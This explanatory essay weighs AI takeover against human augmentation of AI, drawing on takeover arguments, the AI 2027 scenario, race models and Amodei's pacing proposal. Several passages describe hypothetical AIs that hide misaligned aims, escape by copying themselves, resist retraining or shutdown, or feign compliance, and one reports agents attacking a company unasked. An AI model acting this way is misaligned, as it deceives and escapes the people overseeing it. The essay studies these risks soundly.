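# Will AI change society through the people who use it or through an AI takeover?

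## The two pictures and how to tell them apart

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to change society deeply within years or decades, but they disagree about how. Some expect an AI takeover, in which a machine, or a group of machines working as one, takes control from humans. Others expect the change to come from people using AI. They think individuals, firms and new associations will do what only large institutions could do before, and the institutions that now hold society together will lose much of their power. A government that fears a takeover has a small number of companies and data centres to watch, whereas the other kind of change would put its own courts, tax offices and town halls at risk.

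In one possible takeover story, a company uses its best AI model to do most of the research on the next one. The new model is better at research than the staff, so they give it more of the work and let it run the data centres. During training it has picked up an aim that nobody wanted and no test revealed. It behaves well for a year, because bad behaviour would lead the staff to retrain it. Then it copies itself to computers outside the company, takes the money and machinery it needs, and blocks every attempt to shut it down, and governments find out only when the public does.

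In a story that illustrates the other view, people stay in control of AI. A tenant in a large city asks an AI assistant to find everyone who rents from the same landlord. By evening it has found four thousand tenants, drafted an agreement and opened an account for the fees. Within months the tenants are bargaining together and settling disputes through their own arbitration scheme. Patients and shopkeepers copy the method, and so does a gang of fraudsters. The city's housing office still exists, but it takes eleven months to hear a complaint and few people use it.

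### Definitions

The takeover picture is the view that the decisive change will come when one AI system, or a group of AI systems acting as one, gains control against human wishes. In many versions, the system first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals combined. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) reserves the word "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He distinguishes this from a group of humans using AI to seize power, and from a world so full of AI that people can no longer understand or steer it.

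The augmentation picture is the view that the main change will come from people and groups using AI to pursue their own aims and reorganising society as they do. One full statement of it is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It begins with a thought experiment in which cheap x-ray glasses suddenly let everyone see through walls and clothes. The ways society protects privacy no longer work, even though nothing has broken. People could change their customs and get used to nakedness, they could adapt with lead underwear and thicker walls, or the state could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's spectacles. A general agreement not to use the glasses would not hold, because each person gains from owning a pair whatever the others do.

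An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. The tenant's assistant is an example. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the important difference from earlier generative AI is that agents act and directly affect the systems they connect to. They report that the agent software OpenClaw and its derivatives had become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history by early 2026.

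An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes. The time horizon measures how large a task people can hand over to an agent, which matters as much to the founder of a small firm as to anyone worried about an AI carrying out a long plan of its own. The international AI safety report of February 2026 described the horizons over which agents can work alone as "lengthening rapidly", as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

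An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, alter it, and keep running it whatever the developer later decides. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The two camps disagree about what a developer could do with a few months' lead, which determines whether that gap is small.

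Finally, superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The economist Glen Weyl objects to this usage in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence is already all around us in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He has a point about the standard of comparison, since an AI system could outthink every individual scientist without outmatching a state or a large company. But calling both institutions and machines superintelligence makes the question of a machine takeover hard to state, so it is better to keep the word for machines.

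### Three questions inside one contrast

The two pictures differ on three points: who sets the aims, how many centres of power result, and how fast the change comes. An outcome could match one picture on some of these points and the other picture on the rest.

*Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) breaks the subject into six nested questions, including whether the rise of superintelligent machines will be "hard" (very sudden) or "soft", whether a global hegemon will emerge, and whether it will be benevolent. Bess places the hegemon question under a soft rise, as though a sudden one would settle it. But five companies could make the same sudden jump within weeks of each other, leaving five powers instead of one, so it is safer to ask each question separately.

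We can tell who sets the aims by looking at who has effective control, since a human signature on an order proves little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomy as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions accordingly. Applying this definition to a society instead of a person gives a workable test. People set the aims if they can find out what AI systems are doing on their behalf, change the goal, and see the change take effect.

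Centres of power are harder to count, because the number of programs running doesn't show how many there are. Bales remarks that it is unclear how to count AI systems at all, since a million conversations with one model could be a million systems or one system with a million threads. It is better to ask who can overrule whom. If one party can reliably stop or redirect all the others, there is one centre of power, even if the parties go by different names.

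Crossing the question of aims with the question of centres gives four outcomes.

| | One centre of power | Many centres of power |
|---|---|---|
| **AI sets the aims** | AI takeover | Many AI systems outside human control |
| **Humans set the aims** | Power concentration among humans | Dispersed augmentation |

The takeover and augmentation pictures differ both on whether AI systems or humans hold power and on how concentrated that power is, so evidence against one picture does not establish the other. If researchers showed that AI systems reliably obey their owners, that would be strong evidence against AI takeover, but it would leave open whether the world ends up with one owner or a billion. If several developers stayed level with each other for a decade, no single system could dominate, but AI systems with different aims might still trade and compete among themselves while humans had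 little influence. Bales thinks that people in such a world might form alliances with some AI systems against others, which is a better position than facing a single system, but still not a comfortable one.

The first part of *AI and Leviathan* describes liberal democracy as precariously balanced between a global "singleton" (one power that restores order through mass surveillance) and the collapse of states into a patchwork of new organisations built around AI. Change that begins with ordinary people using AI can therefore end with a single power ruling over them all.

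Any of the four outcomes could happen quickly or slowly, but speed probably affects how likely each one is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 are compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Human brains and parliamentary calendars would not speed up, so the effect would resemble a normal century in which everybody is awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. Rivals would have less time to catch up with a leader, and courts and voters would have less time to notice one. Slower change would give them more time, but it wouldn't guarantee that people keep their influence. Under gradual disempowerment, they lose it step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system seizing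 power.

### Four test cases

A founder might run a company alone by directing a thousand agents, which write the software, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. This is dispersed augmentation, because she sets the aims and is one of many founders. The number of agents doesn't affect this classification, just as the number of employees wouldn't, but her control over them could. She can't read everything a thousand agents produce, so she will use agents to check other agents. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, already do this, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the people in charge there may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. The founder is in control if she can change the goal and confirm that the work has changed, but she may not be if she has only the agents' own reports to go by, even though she owns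 the company.

If the head of an AI laboratory seized a government with the help of obedient AI, that would be a case of power concentration. Newspapers would probably call it an AI takeover, but the AI would be doing what its owner told it to. The seizure would also meet the literal definition of augmentation, since a person would be using AI to pursue his own aims and reorganising society, but that view is about many people and groups acting at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover" as a separate danger from AI takeover.

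One of those dangers could lead to the other. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use humans to oversee it. This argument rests on reasoning rather than observation, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI that obeys the plotter during the coup will keep obeying afterward.

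The hardest case to classify looks dispersed, with a million agents serving a million users, but every agent runs on one company's model. Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, points out that having power over others means being able to control them, whether or not anyone uses that ability. On that understanding, a company that could rewrite all million agents overnight is a centre of power even when it leaves them alone.

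A conflict between users, such as a lawsuit, would help to show which outcome this is. If each agent fights for its own user, power is dispersed, at least for now. If both agents steer towards a settlement that suits the company, this is power concentration. If they steer towards something that neither the users nor the company asked for, the case has moved towards AI takeover, even if no single program appears to be in charge. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals, acting in a coordinated way, can sometimes have the same effect as one system with a sweeping goal. An open-weight model would take away the company's switch, but not whatever habits the million copies share from their common training.

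In the last case, a parliament votes, lawfully and with public support, to let an AI system allocate housing and set taxes. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier AI developer Anthropic, has already suggested that a future economy might rely on AI systems to decide how to distribute resources to humans, though he admits deep uncertainty. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes this idea as close to a benevolent dictatorship.

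The parliament case is not a takeover, because nobody has seized anything, but it might be one of the three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes. Domination is illegitimate power over others, and consent can make power legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides a great deal for the players without dominating them. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good daily life, which citizens with well-run housing may still have. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the course of civilisation, which a parliament could bring about by a legal vote.

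Whether it has done so depends on whether members can still judge the system's decisions and take the power back through repeal. If they can, humans set the aims and the AI acts as a civil servant. Members can lose that ability even if the law stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after some months of working with it. Legislators are not annotators or doctors, and parliaments have opposition parties whose job is to object, but the studies suggest how legislators' ability to check the system could weaken. A parliament that can no longer do the work without the system still has the legal right of repeal but can't use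 it in practice. At that point AI sets the aims although no AI has taken over, and neither of the two pictures describes how it happened.

### "Near-term" and "mainly"

Claims about AI's "near-term" effects often come without a date. *AI and Leviathan* predicts in its third part that near-term AI will dramatically alter transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. It gives no date there, though its second part predicts that people today would hardly recognise the American government of 2040. The simplest remedy is to set a time limit, and the end of 2036, ten years on from 2026, is a reasonable one.

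To be usable, a near-term claim needs to give a year and say whether it should still hold once AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats that moment as a turning point, after which a century's worth of technological progress could arrive in less than ten years. A forecast of augmentation that covers only the time before that moment is compatible with a takeover soon after it. Two people who seem to disagree may therefore be describing different periods, one before the turning point and one after.

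"Mainly" is the harder word to define. *AI and Leviathan* argues that people who worry about what AI will do directly are repeating a mistake made about the internet. In the early 2000s, discussions of internet safety dealt with identity theft, cybercrime and the exploitation of children. Those dangers were real, but the internet's indirect effects on politics and culture, including its part in the Arab Spring, turned out to be far larger. One precedent is not enough to support the essay's conclusion. The internet had no aims of its own, so it could not have produced a takeover, and its history does not show whether a technology that pursues goals would follow the same course.

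To judge which picture is right, we can compare who can make binding decisions and get them carried out in 2026 with who can in 2036, and ask which process explains most of the difference. This is a better test than counting changes, because AI-equipped groups might reorganise a thousand trades over nine years, and one seizure of power in the tenth would then decide what became of them all. If AI systems took this power against human wishes, the takeover picture was right, even if the takeover came late and was brief. If the power moved to many people and groups who used AI to organise themselves, the augmentation picture was right. If it moved to one ruling circle whose AI systems obeyed it, neither picture was right.

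### Forecast and recommendation

What will happen is a separate question from what people ought to build, and writers on both sides mix the two. Weyl, in the Harvard Gazette, argues that picturing AI as a machine apart from people leads engineers to build systems that are both more dangerous and less useful. He may be right about what to build, but companies may build the autonomous machine anyway. It is just as easy to mistake a forecast for a recommendation. *AI and Leviathan* forecasts that liberal governments will weaken relative to the rest of society, but it does not welcome this, and its second part urges governments to adopt AI themselves so that they can keep up.

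A less likely outcome can still deserve higher priority. Someone who gives an AI takeover a one-in-twenty chance can consistently put more effort into preventing it than into reforming the courts, because a takeover might be impossible to undo. Forecasts also depend on what people do about the risk. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts parts of the argument that they will and partly because he expects humans to act against the risk. A reader who skipped the precautions because of his guess would undermine the second reason for it.

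## The argument for takeover by a single AI

The argument that a single AI could take over starts from a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He welcomed it, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who expect a takeover think this condition will not be met.

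Later writers worked out the steps between Good's machine and the loss of human control. The full argument has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do most of the research that produces better AI.
2. Progress then accelerates sharply, because each improved system speeds up work on the next.
3. One system gets so far ahead that it holds a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Its aims conflict with human wishes, and its developers do not notice or cannot correct them.
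5. It uses its advantage to take control and keep it.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a chance of about 33%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who has done most to develop the argument, distrusts this kind of calculation because he thinks people who do it tend to set each probability too low and forget that other routes lead to the same outcome. One such route is that several AI systems might take control together, even if none got far ahead of the rest.

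### How one system could get far ahead

Once AI systems do AI research, each improvement to them also makes the researcher more capable, which was not true for most of the field's history, when people did the research. Yudkowsky defended this idea in 2008, in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expected a jump in AI capability that would take weeks or hours and happen inside one project. The resulting system, he thought, could produce decades' worth of technology in a short time.

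Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one further split on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. Steady, moderate growth in AI would require the returns to research to diminish at just the right rate, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

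The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea into a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard further improvement is. O does not depend on I while humans do the work, but it rises with I once the system does most of it. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

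Under the formula, whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which only evidence can settle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperforms humans at most tasks. They were forecasting something nobody had observed, so the result mainly shows that the idea is not fringe.

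As AI progress accelerates, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Bostrom found that the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the runner-up. If an AI developer is six months ahead and capability doubles every two years, its system is about 19% more capable than its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every month, its system is 64 times as capable. Bostrom thought that a fast enough takeoff would probably give a decisive strategic advantage to whichever project started first.

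Even a factor of 64 might not be decisive, because nobody knows how research capability converts into military power. Some analysts worry that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, making it possible to disarm the rival. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks the rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. A state that can still launch its nuclear missiles has not been dominated, though it might become vulnerable to persuasion, bribery or sabotage.

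### Why different aims would lead to a search for power

A system with a decisive advantage would be harmless if it reliably did what people wanted. Bostrom argued that intelligence does not guarantee this, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent system could aim to promote justice, or only to prove as many theorems as possible.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training is likely to give an AI the wrong goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI model until its behaviour scores well, and any aims the model ends up with are a by-product rather than something they wrote into it. Evolution shaped humans in a similar way. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet food because such food supplied energy, and people now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that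 contain almost none. A model could likewise acquire aims that produce high-scoring behaviour in training but quite different behaviour once it has more options.

This comparison shows that such a gap can exist, but gives little indication of how wide it would be. Evolution had no foresight, and it did not inspect human minds or correct them as they developed. AI developers do inspect and correct their systems during development, though imperfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to see how a system behaves once it is strong enough to take over. Developers can observe the system while it is too weak to do so, but once it is strong enough, a mistake can no longer be undone.

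An AI's odd aims would not matter much if they gave it no reason to seek power. Bales takes "power" to mean roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. The system whose only goal is to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, fewer if its developers retrained it to write poetry, and none once it was switched off. It therefore has reasons to acquire computers and to resist being retrained or switched off, even though it bears nobody any ill will. Bostrom argued that most final goals would give an AI similar reasons.

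Bales accepts that this argument deserves attention but raises several objections to it. One is that an AI system may not be goal-driven in the sense the argument requires. Some philosophers hold that an agent must care about things to have goals, and that caring requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this objection should lower our confidence in the argument somewhat but isn't decisive, because future systems might care in this way, and because goals that don't involve caring might be enough to cause trouble.

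Bales also objects that training might limit the means a system will use. Most people would find a million pounds useful but don't steal it, because they have rules about how they may pursue their goals. If training gives AI systems similar rules, the usefulness of power no longer implies that they will seize it. Developers also wouldn't need to get every aim right, since a minimum of respect for people might be enough. Bales adds that language models may make it easier to give a system acceptable goals. He also mentions the idea that any system able to seize power could reflect on moral reasons and come to care about people, though this conflicts with Bostrom's claim about goals and intelligence.

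The most serious of these objections seems to be that an AI could follow rules about the means it uses, because this would break the argument without requiring anyone to solve the whole problem of AI's aims. But the rules would have to hold in situations unlike those in training, even when breaking them would serve the AI's goal. The argument also works best for goals that are never finished. The theorem-prover can always use one more computer, but a system whose goal is to book one flight does not need a billion dollars.

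### From advantage to control

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a strong chess program. A spectator can be sure that the program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Likewise, they argue, people's failure to imagine how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is no evidence that it would lose. It might break into computers, pay or persuade people to work for it, or develop a biological weapon.

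Chess is a favorable example for this argument, however, because both players start with the same pieces and all the rules are known. An AI system starts without factories or soldiers and needs people to keep the power stations running. It would also have to learn some facts about the physical world through slow experiments. Bostrom allows for this by including a period of covert preparation, in which the system hides its aims and builds up resources before it acts openly.

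Two standards for how intelligent the system must be are easy to confuse. Good's machine outdoes any single human. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who then worked at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, described an intelligence explosion as ending with systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". To overpower whole states, a system would need to come close to this second standard. Bales similarly concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

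Yudkowsky and Soares, though, argue in their book that humanity loses no matter who builds superintelligence with present methods. Their argument requires only that AI be stronger than humans, not that one system dominate all other AI systems.

### AI 2027, stage by stage

The best-known attempt to turn these premises into a story with specific dates is *AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

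In 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain builds huge data centres and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has made its algorithmic progress 50% faster. OpenBrain's security is too weak to keep out a capable state. Chinese firms are about six months behind and have about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and their government begins merging their research into one national effort. In the United States, AI takes over much of the work of junior programmers, and ten thousand people protest in Washington. The Department of Defense starts buying OpenBrain's services, but its procurement rules slow it down.

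Early in 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of research. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, but does not know whether it would try. Officials in Washington learn of this, and soon after, Chinese spies steal the model. The White House responds by tightening security and authorising cyberattacks on the Chinese project. Agent-3, which arrives in the spring, programs better than any human, and the company's engineers now manage teams of AIs. By summer most of the engineers can contribute little, and the public gets a cheaper version of the model.

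Agent-4, which appears in September 2027, is a better AI researcher than any human and has acquired aims of its own. It pretends to comply while arranging for its successor to serve it instead of OpenBrain. Researchers find signs of this, somebody leaks their memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with the Chinese project about two months behind.

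The story then has two endings. In one, the committee lets Agent-4 keep working, and it builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to the government and the economy. Agent-5 eventually strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and a common successor replaces them both and kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in charge, but by then the government has pooled the leading companies' computing power, and a small committee controls the strongest AI.

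People still make the decisions at nearly every stage, and institutions do respond, but they respond late and with information that comes mostly from the company or the AI itself. Rival AI systems combine in the first ending, and the second is a case of power concentration, so neither matches the simple picture of one AI outpacing everyone.

AI 2027 describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and says events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. It also points out a limit on acceleration. If ordinary research would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, research a hundred times faster would hit them within 18 to 37 days. The leader would have an enormous advantage for some weeks, but rivals could later catch up if everyone faces the same ceiling.

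### Why companies and states hurry

The committee in *AI 2027* has a reason to take the risk because its members believe that stopping would let China control the future. Even careful people can join a race if they believe the winner will take everything, whether or not that belief is true.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a simple model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. Each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so each can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety a little. Its rivals then have reason to cut theirs too.

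States face what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Rendall and colleagues describe how the idea of an AI race took hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and in 2026 President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues think China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, American efforts to win the race could persuade China to join it.

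*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models an AI race as a game between two states that can either race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. If both states fear losing control enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race, even when they know the race will probably end badly. At intermediate levels of fear, both would prefer a joint pause, but neither trusts the other to keep it. In another case, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

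Two of their results concern beliefs. A pause holds more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller, and confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing. So if a politician announces that the winner takes everything, and rivals believe him, he makes restraint harder for all of them.

It might seem that greater fear of disaster would always calm things down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why it might not. Suppose each side thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The gain from finishing first instead of second is then

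pV − K + D(p − q)

where V is the value of the prize, K the cost of the project and D the damage from a disaster. Each side puts the chance that its own AI would be safe at p, and the chance for its rival's at q. If D is ten times V, and a developer believes that p is 90% and q is 80%, the last term alone is worth as much as the whole prize. A worse possible disaster makes the developer keener to get there first. This conflicts with the conclusion of Roussel and colleagues only on the surface, since their states can prevent the danger by pausing together, whereas here the developer expects somebody to build the system regardless.

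Winning the race may also be worth less than the competitors think. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing makes strategic sense only if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, which is also when war and loss of control are most likely. It concludes that both sides would do better to hold back, provided each trusts the other to do the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a plan to dominate the world with advanced AI may be fundamentally flawed because the AI will probably have its own goals. A government could therefore win the race but be unable to control the AI it built.

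These models show how belief in a decisive advantage can create a race, but they cannot show how much of today's competition comes from that belief. AI companies would have reasons to hurry without it, because they need to win customers and repay investors.

### A proposal from inside the industry

By September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, was publicly calling for AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, he thinks AI progress has become drastically faster since the summer, mostly because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

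Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he thinks that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
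- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise forbid it.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The reactions followed the race argument. According to Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, Bloomberg News had reported the day before that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. Altman then endorsed the essay. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

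*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, finds a tension in the plan, which asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls. Doing both has some merit, since Roussel and colleagues find that rivals are most likely to race each other when they are level. The article also questions whether a slowdown could be verified, and that objection is harder to answer. Amodei takes the American–Soviet arms limitation talks as his model, but those treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

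People disagree about whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the country can slow down and stay ahead because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese developers rely on following American ones closely, so they would make less progress if the Americans slowed down.

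In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei went on to propose legislation that includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also concedes that when Anthropic leads the field, it sets a stronger example but speeds up everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as into its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some members of Congress want to ban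 superintelligence altogether.

Amodei's testimony supports the claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research, though he runs a company whose value depends on people believing in powerful AI. His testimony doesn't support the whole takeover argument, and he doesn't claim it does. He believes careful developers can keep the risks very small.

### Hanson's objection: innovation comes from many places

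In the 2008 debate, Hanson accepted that machines might one day transform the economy, but he objected to the idea that one project could do it alone. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements that different people discover and that spread through trade and copying. Capable systems also need a lot of detailed knowledge, which is expensive for one team to build. He therefore expected growth to speed up across much of the world economy, with no single machine leaving the rest behind.

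Hanson illustrated the point with an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells investors that its tools are so good at making better tools that it will soon overtake the whole economy. A sensible investor would ask why earlier toolmakers had not done the same. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and believed his team's software would help it write even better software. Engelbart was right about how useful such tools would be, but the gains went to the whole computer industry.

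Yudkowsky replied that the tools in these examples, such as those of Engelbart's team, made people more productive but left their brains unchanged. An AI that redesigns itself could improve its own mind, and it would not need to sell the improvements to anyone. He noted that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet the differences gave humans control of the planet, and chimpanzees got no share of it through trade. In 2017 he added the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without a stock of human knowledge. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson was not persuaded, because success at one board game is weak evidence about skills that draw on many kinds of knowledge.

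Language models have since provided some support for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. In Hanson's favour, they learn from a large body of human writing, which fits his emphasis on accumulated knowledge, and several companies have built models of similar strength. But they also replaced many specialised programs with one general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, and few organisations can afford to train the best models. Hanson's account seems to better describe the years when people did most of the research. His evidence is much weaker for a time when they no longer do, because no toolmaker in history could redesign its own mind.

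### Christiano's case for a continuous rise

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the sudden jump differently in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that someone will probably build an AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it. People will put the weaker system to work, and it will already have changed the world by the time the stronger one arrives.

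Christiano made this view precise by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At today's rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes more than two decades. So the word "slow" is misleading. Christiano expected AI to have enormous effects earlier than people who predicted a sudden jump did, because he thought the world would change dramatically before superintelligence existed.

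Christiano also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting our ancestors for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once other changes had made it possible. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities and would exploit even a half-formed one immediately, so an abrupt jump is less likely.

When the two debated the question in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that economic output might not give a warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most industries until a system was already strong enough to take over. He also doubted that smooth curves help much with prediction, because a measure such as a model's average error can improve steadily while the abilities that matter appear at times nobody predicted.

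Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. The result favours Yudkowsky only modestly, since he had also thought it unlikely. It is also little evidence on whether one system would pull far ahead of the rest, because two companies reached the standard in the same month.

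If Christiano is right, governments and rival developers would see powerful AI coming and would have strong systems of their own when it arrived. They might still fall behind, because if progress is steep enough, a developer six months ahead is far ahead in capability, even if progress is smooth. Continuous progress therefore makes a decisive advantage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

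## Whether faster AI research would put one developer far ahead

The argument for takeover by a single AI relies on two claims that people easily confuse. The first is that AI research speeds itself up, and the second is that this speed-up puts one developer far ahead of its rivals. Research might speed up across the whole industry without putting anyone far ahead, or one company might pull ahead without any such speed-up, by buying more chips.

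### A growth model with fixed hardware

To study whether AI research can speed itself up, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research raises A at the rate

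dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ is the return to that effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes discoveries come about 50% faster instead of twice as fast, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become once researchers have found the obvious ones.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

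A^(λ−β)

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23%, so the next doubling takes only 0.81 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the ten doublings needed to make the software about a thousand times as efficient take 28 months, instead of 60 at a constant pace.

With β at 0.9, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing AI workforce can make up for. Each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about fifteen years. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation isn't enough for an explosion if β is too high, which Good overlooked in his original argument.

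When λ exceeds β, the model also implies that efficiency in the example becomes infinite after 32 months, which is absurd. Real software would approach some limit first, so the exponents can stay constant only for a while.

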